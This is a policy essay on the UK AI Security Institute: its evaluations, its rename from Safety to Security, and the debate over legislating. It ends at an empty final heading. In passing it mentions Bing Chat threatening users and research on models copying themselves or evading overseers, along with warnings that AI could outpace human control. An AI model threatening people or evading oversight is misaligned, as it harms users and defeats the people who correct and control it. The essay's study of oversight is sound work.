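# Understanding AI before regulating it: the UK AI Safety Institute's evidence-first approach and its critics

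## The institute, its powers and its change of name

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, often before their release, and report their findings to ministers and the developers. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and a Labour minister gave it its present name in February 2025. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies. They also point out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model unless legislation gives it that power.

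Britain built a testing body first and left binding rules for developers until later. "Understand before regulating" is a summary of that policy, not an official phrase. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, has the closest official wording. It says the first step is to "better understand the capabilities and risks" of advanced AI, and that this understanding would "then inform our regulatory framework".

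### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

The policy goes back to a March 2023 white paper, a formal statement of government plans. It created no new regulator and proposed no AI law. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and competition, would use the powers they already had to apply five general principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions). This works fairly well for a product with one use, such as software that reads X-rays, which a medicines regulator can examine. It works less well for a frontier model, because the same model drafts contracts, writes code and answers questions about chemistry, and no existing regulator had the job of examining the model itself.

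The government also had few people with expertise in frontier AI. In April 2023 Sunak and his technology secretary announced a taskforce on advanced AI models, with an initial £100 million. According to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), its chair, Ian Hogarth, found one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience, when he arrived in June at the taskforce's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Eleven weeks later, by his count, the team had more than 50 years of frontier AI research experience between them. He argued that the taskforce needed them because tests of dangerous capabilities required "a neutral third party", or else AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

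Hogarth knew those companies as an investor. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) reports that he had stakes in more than 50 AI firms and co-wrote an annual report on the state of the field. In April 2023 he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning that the corporate race towards "God-like" AI might, at worst, destroy the human race. He took the government post without pay and agreed to divest from companies building foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) or safety tools for them. Despite the essay, he told the magazine that the taskforce would put nearer risks first, such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. He also thought £100 million could make some difference in safety research, though a company might spend that much training a single model.

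Jade Leung, the institute's first chief technology officer, had worked on AI governance for most of her career. According to BusinessCloud, she co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and headed its research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020. She later led the governance team at OpenAI. She left in October 2023, taking a large pay cut, to build AISI's research teams and design its tests. In TIME's *Jade Leung* (2024), she said that decisions about how to govern AI should rest with "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people".

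On 1 and 2 November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the same time, and Hogarth remained its chair. The countries at the summit agreed to a shared report on the state of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, would lead it and AISI would house its secretariat. The government promised to keep funding the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, so long as the need could be shown. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, puts its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100.

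### What AISI does, and what it may not do

Much of AISI's work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In the simplest kind, a program asks a model hundreds or thousands of questions, on topics such as virology or breaking into a network, and scores the answers. This takes few resources, so staff can repeat it on every new model to spot trends. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running these tests, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it. More demanding evaluations give the model tools and a long task instead of a question. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that in AISI's cyber tests the length of task that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since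 late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

Question sets can mislead, because a model may know the answers and still be little use to an attacker, or do badly only because the testers asked in the wrong way. AISI therefore also uses expert red-teaming, in which specialists such as chemists or security researchers try to get dangerous help from a model or bypass its safeguards, adjusting their approach as they learn how it responds. They can find weaknesses that no fixed set of questions would reveal. How many they find depends on their skill and the time they have, and they might get past a model's safeguards in the second week after failing in the first.

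Neither method shows directly whether a model makes an untrained person more dangerous. To test that, researchers run something like a clinical trial, in which one group of novices uses the model and another has only ordinary internet search. Both groups attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, such as a laboratory procedure, and the difference between their results is the "uplift" the model provides. Such studies come closest to answering the government's 2023 question of whether a model can "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker". But they are slow and expensive, and a developer may well release a better model before the results are in.

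The UK government acknowledged in AISI's founding paper that evaluations might not reveal the limits of a model's capabilities or assure anyone that its safeguards work. AISI would therefore not designate any system as "safe", and the paper's definition of an evaluation rules out a pass/fail test. The institute would also take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It was "not a regulator" and would not determine what regulation the government adopted. AISI has no power to stop a developer from releasing a model after an alarming result. A developer can also decline the test altogether, since access rests on voluntary agreement.

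### From "Safety" to "Security"

Labour, which had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, took office in July 2024. On 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a defence trade body's copy of the announcement, says the new name was meant to reflect dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It adds that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and its subjects would include the use of AI to make images of child abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

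Ten days later, Kyle gave his reasons more fully in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He said that the name better matched "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that none of the benefits of AI were possible without dealing with its risks. Other parts of his department would handle bias, through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI products are trustworthy. In a letter of the same date to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations". He had also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

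At Munich Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but the same announcement dropped bias from it. The 2023 founding paper only partly supports his claim. It set four early priorities for testing. One of them, "dual-use capabilities", covered cybercrime, biology, chemistry and weapons, so most of the dangers Kyle named had been on the list from the beginning. Two more were the strength of safeguards and loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer restrain a capable system. The fourth was societal impacts, under which the government had listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* recalls that Sunak had also promised the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

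The meaning of "security" had also changed. The founding paper put both safety and security in scope, but it used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. It treated the harm that a criminal or a hostile state might do with a model as a safety matter. Much of what Kyle now called security was therefore work the institute already did as safety. What he actually removed was bias, and he needed no vote to do so because no Act of Parliament sets AISI's remit and a minister can narrow it in a speech.

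Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation whose work on societal impacts the government had said in 2023 it would build on. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said he was "deeply concerned" at the removal of bias from AISI's scope and doubted that the government still had a plan for it. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reproduces a fuller text of his statement, which also mentions inequality, jobs and the environment, and calls the narrowing "out of step with what the public wants and expects". Kyle later claimed the opposite about the public, and his letter cites no polling. Both men also cited the Bengio report, which AISI helps to produce. Kyle cited its warning that danger may come "from the models themselves", and Birtwistle cited its finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases. Kyle's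 letter partly answers the doubt about a plan. It mentions schemes to develop remedies for bias and to encourage responsible adoption across the economy, but as he describes them, neither is a programme for testing frontier models for bias before release.

Heidy Khlaaf objected on other grounds. In 2023 the taskforce had named her to lead its cybersecurity work with the firm Trail of Bits, and by 2025 she was chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed the prospect of scrutiny of defence AI but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would give such systems "a clean chit" too early. She wanted evaluation kept apart from partnerships with industry. Her worry is fair, because although AISI certifies nothing, a developer can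 still tell its customers that a government body tested the model. The announcement of the institute's new name also included a government partnership with Anthropic, one of the developers whose models AISI tests, though a separate unit had struck that deal.

Hogarth defended the change by saying that the institute had focused on security "from the start", and there is good evidence for this. Three of the first seven members of the taskforce's advisory board came from the national security side of government, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. When TIME described Leung's tests in 2024, they concerned cyber, biological and chemical attacks and models escaping human control, but not bias. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster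 adoption of AI, also said the institute had always looked mainly at extreme risks. She argued that a new name "achieves little" and would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. This evidence suggests that Kyle mainly gave up a public commitment to work on bias, rather than a central part of the testing.

In the same week as the name change, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and in June 2025 the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, treats the British institute's new name as part of a turn away from safety and towards American priorities. That may be right about diplomacy, but it is hard to sustain as an account of the institute's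 research, because work on loss of control continued. AISI still lists among its research areas alignment (whether models behave as intended), control (how to oversee models that do not) and autonomy, which includes whether a model can copy itself or evade its overseers. It also studies how AI might influence people's views, so part of its earlier societal agenda remains.

By late 2026 loss of control had, if anything, become more prominent. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote about the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports their view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's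 *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and said that AISI would propose new international standards for the G20 countries to discuss.

### Who runs it now

The two signatories, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, are new to their posts, but both worked on AI in government before the institute existed. The founding director was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant from Sunak's private office. Adam Beaumont replaced him in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the appointment of de Zoete as director and Burnikell as chief strategy officer. De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser and, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, led the government's work on the Bletchley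 summit and the creation of AISI. Burnikell had been head of safety at the taskforce before it became the institute, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*.

Hogarth is still chair. Leung, who had also become the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announces her new roles as vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The AI Taskforce is a new unit for AI strategy at the centre of government and has little in common with Hogarth's 2023 taskforce except the name. AISI's list of its leaders does not include a new chief technology officer.

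The institute has also changed departments. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and shared out its functions. *Machinery of Government changes* assigns AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed DSIT as its parent department.

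## The case for understanding first

The case for testing models before regulating their developers rests on four claims. First, developers know far more about their models than the state does, and they should not be the only people who check them. Second, a law has to specify things that someone can measure, and one passed too early may miss the real danger, go out of date or hold back useful work. Third, a government can learn what it needs without a law, by hiring researchers and agreeing access with developers. Fourth, what it learns will let it act in time.

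### Who marks the homework

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) said that the only organisations testing AI for safety were the ones building it. He said that even they did not always know what their models might become able to do, and that they had an incentive to build the best models quickest. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

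Hogarth had made a similar argument to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee six weeks earlier. In the transcript of that hearing, *Large language models* (2023), he credited OpenAI with a "really earnest effort" to assess GPT-4 before releasing it. But he worried that private firms had led the field for a decade and had hired away many of the academics who might have checked their work. He was also concerned that the firms were trying to judge the risk of cyber or biological attacks without the people in government who had spent their careers on those threats. He told the peers that the taskforce's core objective was "state capacity".

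Hogarth compared this with embryo research. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, had reminded the committee that 12 years passed between the first use of in vitro fertilisation in 1978 and the Act of Parliament that governs it, with a report by the philosopher Mary Warnock in between. With AI, she said, "we do not have 12 years". Hogarth thought Britain had handled embryo research well because its universities and public sector already understood the technology. Baroness Harding, a committee member, replied that Warnock was not a biologist and that Hogarth's own advisory board had no ethicist. He called this a "sequencing challenge", with national security first and other subjects to follow.

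### What a law would have to measure

Legislators need science to give them limits that an inspector can check. The embryo law, for example, forbids anyone to keep a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, but nobody has a comparable number for frontier models.

Sunak's answer to the risks he described was "not to rush to regulate", and he gave two reasons. The first was that his government would, on principle, always presume in favour of innovation. For the second, he asked how anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". Only the second reason weakens as the government learns more about AI.

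A law might, for example, ban developers from releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Few people would object, but officials would first have to decide how much help is substantial, and compared with what. They might choose an uplift trial on a harmless stand-in task, with 50 novices in each group. If 10 succeed with ordinary internet search and 15 succeed with the model, the model appears to raise the success rate from 20% to 30%. But with groups that small, the 95% margin of error runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 27, so the result is consistent both with a model that gives no help and with one that more than doubles a novice's chances. To narrow the margin to 5 points either way, the testers would need about 570 people in each group.

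Even a precise result would apply to the stand-in task and not the weapon, so officials would need evidence that success at one predicts success at the other. They would also have to decide how long testers should spend trying to get the model's best performance, and whether to test it with its safeguards on. If the developer plans to publish the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), testing without safeguards is fairer, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

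Evaluators also have to choose which models to test, since nobody can run a trial with over a thousand people on all of them. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's formal reply to the consultation on its white paper, suggested filtering models by the amount of computing power used to train them and their scores on tests of risky capabilities. DSIT thought the combination could predict capabilities "reasonably well" for the time being. But in the same document it asked whether computing power was a useful proxy and what a combined threshold would look like, and it gave no figure. Any figure would also have become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power.

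To enforce a rule, a regulator would also have to see the model before release, employ people able to repeat the developer's tests, and have the power to stop a company that may have no office in Britain. Without those staff, it would have to rely on the developer's own results, which was Sunak's original concern.

AISI's first year of work supports this. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models and that "there is no one test which is the test". At a summit in Seoul that May, 28 international partners had agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without suitable precautions, including the ability to help with chemical and biological weapons and to evade human oversight. Six months later, AISI and its partners were still working on the specific thresholds.

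All this is a strong argument against writing that particular ban in 2023, but a much weaker one against a duty to tell the government about a new model, hand it over for testing or report accidents. Such duties need a definition of who is covered, which is hard to write, but they don't need a measure of danger. They would also produce some of the evidence a later ban would need.

### Learning by agreement

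Supporters of the approach reply that the government could get that evidence anyway. Before the Bletchley summit, the technology secretary asked seven frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies, and according to DSIT all seven did. Sunak said the companies had already given Britain "privileged access to their models", which no other country had. DSIT saw these voluntary steps as a way to "test and learn what works" before legislating.

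Hiring was harder, and Hogarth told the Lords that most of the taskforce's early spending went on researchers, whom private companies were offering ten times as much. Even so, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, he reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested at least one frontier model before its release. He thought government could keep up with AI only if it could "ship fast and iterate", as a software company does. This speed is probably the best practical argument for an institute over a statute. When Hogarth's researchers foresaw AI agents (systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions), they began building tests for them straight away, whereas Parliament would have needed months to amend an Act.

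Hogarth ended that report with the "core tenets" of the government's AI strategy. One was that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation". Another was that policymakers needed people who could assess the risks empirically, and he called this AISI's core work. He was setting out the strategy of the prime minister and the technology secretary, so the passage is better evidence of their views than of his own.

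DSIT acknowledged the weakness of relying on voluntary agreements. It noted that developers were competing intensely and that their commercial incentives might not always match the public good. It also expected voluntary arrangements to become much harder to manage if more companies learned to build highly capable models.

### Knowing when to act

Evidence is of little use unless governments act on it. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI's tests gave governments a basis "to decide if, when and how to intervene". In their plan, scientists would first establish what current models could do, governments would then agree on red lines, and testers would track how close new models came to them. Countries would agree in advance how to respond, so that they had a "developed reflex" when the time came.

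For Britain, the nearest thing to a settled response was a paragraph in DSIT's February 2024 document. It accepted that AI would eventually require legislation in every country, "once understanding of risk has matured". Until then, the government would consider binding rules only if it judged that:

- existing measures no longer dealt adequately with the risks;
- it had found measures that would reduce those risks in a targeted way;
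- it could not be confident enough that every relevant company would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- it could impose duties that would cut risk significantly without "unduly dampening innovation and competition".

These conditions are imprecise. They contain no figures, dates or test results, and the government alone decides whether they are met. If it decides that all five are, it has promised only to consider a law. DSIT had also nearly conceded that one of them was met when it wrote, a few pages earlier, that many existing laws and regulators' remits "may not effectively mitigate the risks" from the most capable general-purpose models.

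There is a reasonable defence of the vagueness, since any numerical trigger DSIT set in early 2024 would have run into the measurement problems described above and might have looked foolish within a year. But vague conditions also mean that nobody outside government can use them to show that the time for waiting is over. An alarming result from AISI would be relevant to several of the conditions without settling whether any had been met.

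The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the review that Bengio leads, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can improve quickly and sometimes unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to decide before much evidence exists. Measures taken early may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. Bengio and his colleagues do not say which of these outcomes governments should prefer to risk.

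They describe two ways to ease the dilemma. One is an early-warning system that triggers specific measures when new evidence of risk appears. AISI supplies the warnings, but the February 2024 conditions leave open which measures would follow. The other is to require developers to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it. A risk that nobody understands would then be a reason to hold back the model, whereas the British approach treats it as a reason to hold off on making rules.

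### Hogarth and Leung on regulation

Neither of the institute's two best-known leaders opposed binding rules. Hogarth's *Financial Times* essay, published two months before he went to work for the British government, called for governments to slow the race towards "God-like" AI. He outlined an idea he called "the Island", under which researchers could try to build such systems only inside a highly secure facility. Attempts elsewhere would be illegal, and nothing could leave the facility for commercial use until it was provably safe. No British minister has proposed anything so drastic. Hogarth also expected that governments would probably act only after a catastrophe.

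He gave the Lords no direct view on whether to legislate. When a bishop on the committee asked what government should do over the next three years, he discussed the difference between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones, which the developer keeps on its own computers. He saw benefits in open models, such as competition and transparency, but said a closed model gives a government "something closer to an off switch", while the spread of an open one can be irreversible. This matters for any policy of learning first, because a government that discovers a danger late can still ask a company to withdraw a closed model but can do little about an open one.

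Leung's record is clearer. In July 2023, while still at OpenAI, she was a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by a large group led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper called industry self-regulation an important first step but argued that government would have to go further. It proposed a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report so that regulators could see what they were building, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. The paper notes that not every author endorsed every claim, but Leung's later essay with Ilott points the same way. She and Ilott welcomed the new Labour government's plan to put AISI on a statutory footing as "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed.

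The reporting duty in the 2023 paper is also relevant to the claim that a government can learn about AI without passing a law, because Leung and her co-authors treated law partly as a way to gather information.

### The argument in 2026

Ministers now defend the evidence-first approach more by pointing to what the institute can already do than to gaps in their own knowledge. In February 2026 Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in a session published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that the government would build expertise first and then regulate quickly where things went wrong. He gave the example of online safety, where ministers had found that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act and were seeking powers to close the gap. He also said he had seen "no reason to suggest" that AISI's design needed reform.

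Narayan went further in July, when the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over their models. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he replied that Britain had "used state capacity as the driver of the outcome rather than regulatory specification". He said Britain was the only country apart from the United States that could test the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release, and that he knew of no country outside America that had got such access through a statute. He asked why Britain should change a method that was working. He did not rule out a statute "at some point", but he also pointed out that British law could not stop capable open models from coming out of China.

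Narayan's argument differs from Sunak's. Sunak's question about laws for something "we don't yet fully understand" implies that the government will stop waiting once it understands enough. Narayan's reasoning would hold however much the government knew, as long as companies kept giving AISI access to their models. It also addresses only access, and a developer could give AISI every model it makes and still be free to ignore the findings.

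In October, Narayan (2026) recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but that they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan is right that rules need experts behind them, but an Act of Parliament created the inspectors' jobs and gave them the right to enter the mills, so the example supports having both laws and experts. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and not to "look to law alone". Four days earlier, Breese (2026) had reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

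At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, made his own case to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question him. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset", and read from a letter its directors had just sent him. They wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

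Burnham responded with four principles: people must be able to control AI; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check developers' work, perhaps from inside the companies; and AI must serve the public good. He proposed them as the start of an international agreement, which the Prime Minister's Office calls the "Manchester Compact" and which Britain hopes to secure when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The state's own experts had warned a prime minister and he had responded, which is close to what was promised in 2023. Burnham also faced the evidence dilemma. After three years of testing, AISI could tell him that the danger was growing but not how far it would go, and he called for guardrails without waiting for a firmer answer.

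## The case that the approach delays legislation

Critics of the British approach complain that ministers have had a state testing body since 2023 and still have no general law for the companies it tests. Few of these critics want less testing. Some think Britain knew enough to write rules before the institute opened. Others object that ministers never explained how much knowledge they were waiting for, or argue that a law would have been the quickest way to get it.

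### Laws older than the technology

Several Oxford academics responded to Sunak on the day he said he would not rush to regulate AI. One was Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, whose reply appears in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He called the idea that we do not understand AI "overly bleak", because researchers had spent years explaining how these systems work and mapping their main social and ethical risks. He also thought Sunak had the order wrong, because a government that waits to see what a technology does lets companies decide what is possible and then tries to limit the harm, without ever questioning their business models.

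Mittelstadt's examples were anti-discrimination laws and the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which restricted fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. The directive's drafters didn't need to know about large language models, because they were regulating what happens to the person rather than the software.

But Britain still had laws of this kind in 2023, and the government's white paper relied on existing regulators to apply them to AI. The examples therefore support Sunak's policy almost as well as Mittelstadt's criticism of it. They also concern harms that an organisation does to an identifiable person. If a model helps a novice to make a pathogen, there is no decision, such as a refused loan, to appeal against, and the problem of measuring that help remains. Mittelstadt's argument is stronger for privacy, copyright and discrimination,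 the near-term risks that most concerned him.

His colleague Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, also wanted regulation, with checks before launch on systems that decide who gets finance or education. But he thought Britain's choices were "quite frankly irrelevant" to most AI companies, which would follow one global standard, probably the EU's. If he is right, Britain loses less by delaying than critics suppose, at least for ordinary commercial products. His argument applies less to a duty to report accidents to the British authorities, because a foreign law would not impose one.

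### How much understanding is enough

The second complaint is that a government can always say it needs to know more. The February 2024 conditions for considering a law, for instance, contained no date or figure. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that industries have exploited this before. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies seldom had to prove that their products were safe, because it was enough to keep saying that the science was unsettled. The paper quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

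Casper and his co-authors add that the evidence can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings. A government that waits to observe harm will do badly with any danger that arrives suddenly. It will also tend to act on whatever is easiest to measure. For example, developers can train a model not to insult a group of people while subtler prejudices, which are harder to detect, persist in the associations it makes.

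However, the tobacco comparison fits Britain poorly. Most of the people the paper criticises for demanding more evidence are American politicians, investors and academics. AISI is a public body whose tests have given ministers reasons to worry, whereas the tobacco companies paid for roughly the opposite. Ministers also have a good excuse for not setting a threshold, but not for failing to set a timetable. They could commit to telling Parliament every year whether their conditions for a law are met, and why, without first deciding how much help with a weapon is too much.

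### Rules that produce evidence

The paper's most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to hurry process regulation, because those rules give governments the information they lack.

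The three researchers list 15 goals for such rules. Developers would register their most capable systems, assess the risks and let an independent body do the same, document their security and shutdown procedures, monitor how people use the models after release, and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers. When they scored seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the EU met nine of the goals in full and five in part. Britain met one, because it had AISI.

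This scorecard measures laws and institutions on paper, not what anyone has learned from them. Canada also scored one, for an institute it had only recently set up. AISI has obtained a good deal of evidence by agreement, which weakens the argument that Britain is delaying rules until it has evidence that only rules can produce.

AISI cannot easily find out through testing what a developer already knows about its model. An outside tester who arrives shortly before release might find a fault and never learn that an engineer had noticed it months earlier. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat became hostile and threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the product and, according to the paper, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a reason not to investigate too carefully. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down a product's dangers, because an opponent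 could use the record against them in court. A legal duty to assess and record risks would change that incentive, whereas a voluntary agreement lets the company choose what it records and shares.

The paper also answers two objections from industry. The first is that the duties would be burdensome. Casper and his co-authors reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most burdensome ones. This is less reassuring for a smaller company without staff for such work, although a threshold based on computing power or cost would exempt most small firms. The second objection is that disclosure would lead to stricter laws. They accept that it might, but only if the information persuaded legislators, and they see no good reason to prevent that in a democracy.

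### Too much safety, according to the Lords

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had questioned Hogarth the previous autumn, seemed to make the opposite criticism. Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024) reports that the committee thought the government was too narrowly focused on safety and risked missing the technology's opportunities. The peers wanted more attention to these opportunities and to near-term security and societal risks. They expected Britain to fall behind its competitors otherwise and depend on foreign companies for a critical technology, according to a summary by SCL, a British technology law society. They also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which the companies that dominate a market shape its rules.

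Tech Monitor reported that this criticism surprised industry observers, because they thought of the government as rather hands-off. Both views can be right, since ministers had talked a great deal about extreme risks but legislated very little. The committee objected to the emphasis on those risks, not to new legal powers. *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, lists the committee's proposals, which include investigatory and sanctioning powers for some regulators, a legal review of liability, and common methods for auditing models. The peers wanted Britain to "regulate proportionately" and find its own course.

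### The bill that did not arrive

Labour's June 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". AISI was seven months old, so the party evidently did not think the science had to be finished first. The King's Speech in July, which sets out a government's legislative programme, was more tentative. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but they listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within a year. His bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI an independent body, giving it the statutory footing that Ilott and Leung had welcomed.

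In February 2025 Casper and his co-authors still thought draft legislation might exist "within a few months". That month The Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the new Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a bigger bill that would also cover copyright, which the Commons and the Lords had just spent weeks disputing. In written answers to Parliament that year, ministers described the proposals as narrowly targeted and promised a consultation, but set no date. In September Kyle moved to the business department and Liz Kendall replaced him.

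In December 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers from several parties called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, in an appeal organised by the campaign group Control AI. Narayan responded to a Commons debate on AI safety the same month. He began with a question about growth and a new package of reforms and investment, and told MPs that science, technology and AI would lead the country's future prosperity (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

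The uncertainty also bothered people who wanted light regulation. In January 2026, one peer complained that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed measures while the government left them "in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In June, another peer noted that ministers, who were legislating on cyber security, "have hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety". The peer's explanation was that the United States feared falling behind China, while Britain feared impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

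Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, and the bill Starmer had promised had still not appeared. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that by 22 July peers were using an urgent question about the break-up of DSIT, the department responsible for the bill, to press the new administration on its strategy and funding for AI and science.

Lack of evidence explains little of this delay after July 2024. Sunak gave it as a reason, but Labour's manifesto and Kyle's November plan both assumed that Britain knew enough to begin. The later postponements were reportedly due to Washington and copyright. The evidence about Washington comes from anonymous sources, but it is consistent with Britain's decision that same month to side with the United States at the Paris summit. Concern for growth is easier to document because ministers discussed it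 openly. The changes of minister and prime minister probably added to the delay. Narayan told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that expertise should come before regulation, but AISI had been testing models for more than two years by then, and he was describing a general method rather than a particular gap in knowledge. AISI probably made the delay easier to defend, because ministers under pressure could point to its work.

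In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights published a cross-party call for a new AI law and a single regulator with enforcement powers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose".

At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan gave a different reason for not legislating. According to Breese, he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He argued that the country lacked the power and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

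John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but that is not a ban. Copyright law also gives Britain little control over training abroad. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it accepted there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain. If an American company built a superintelligent system, British users and infrastructure could be exposed to it wherever the servers were.

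### A clause in the cyber bill

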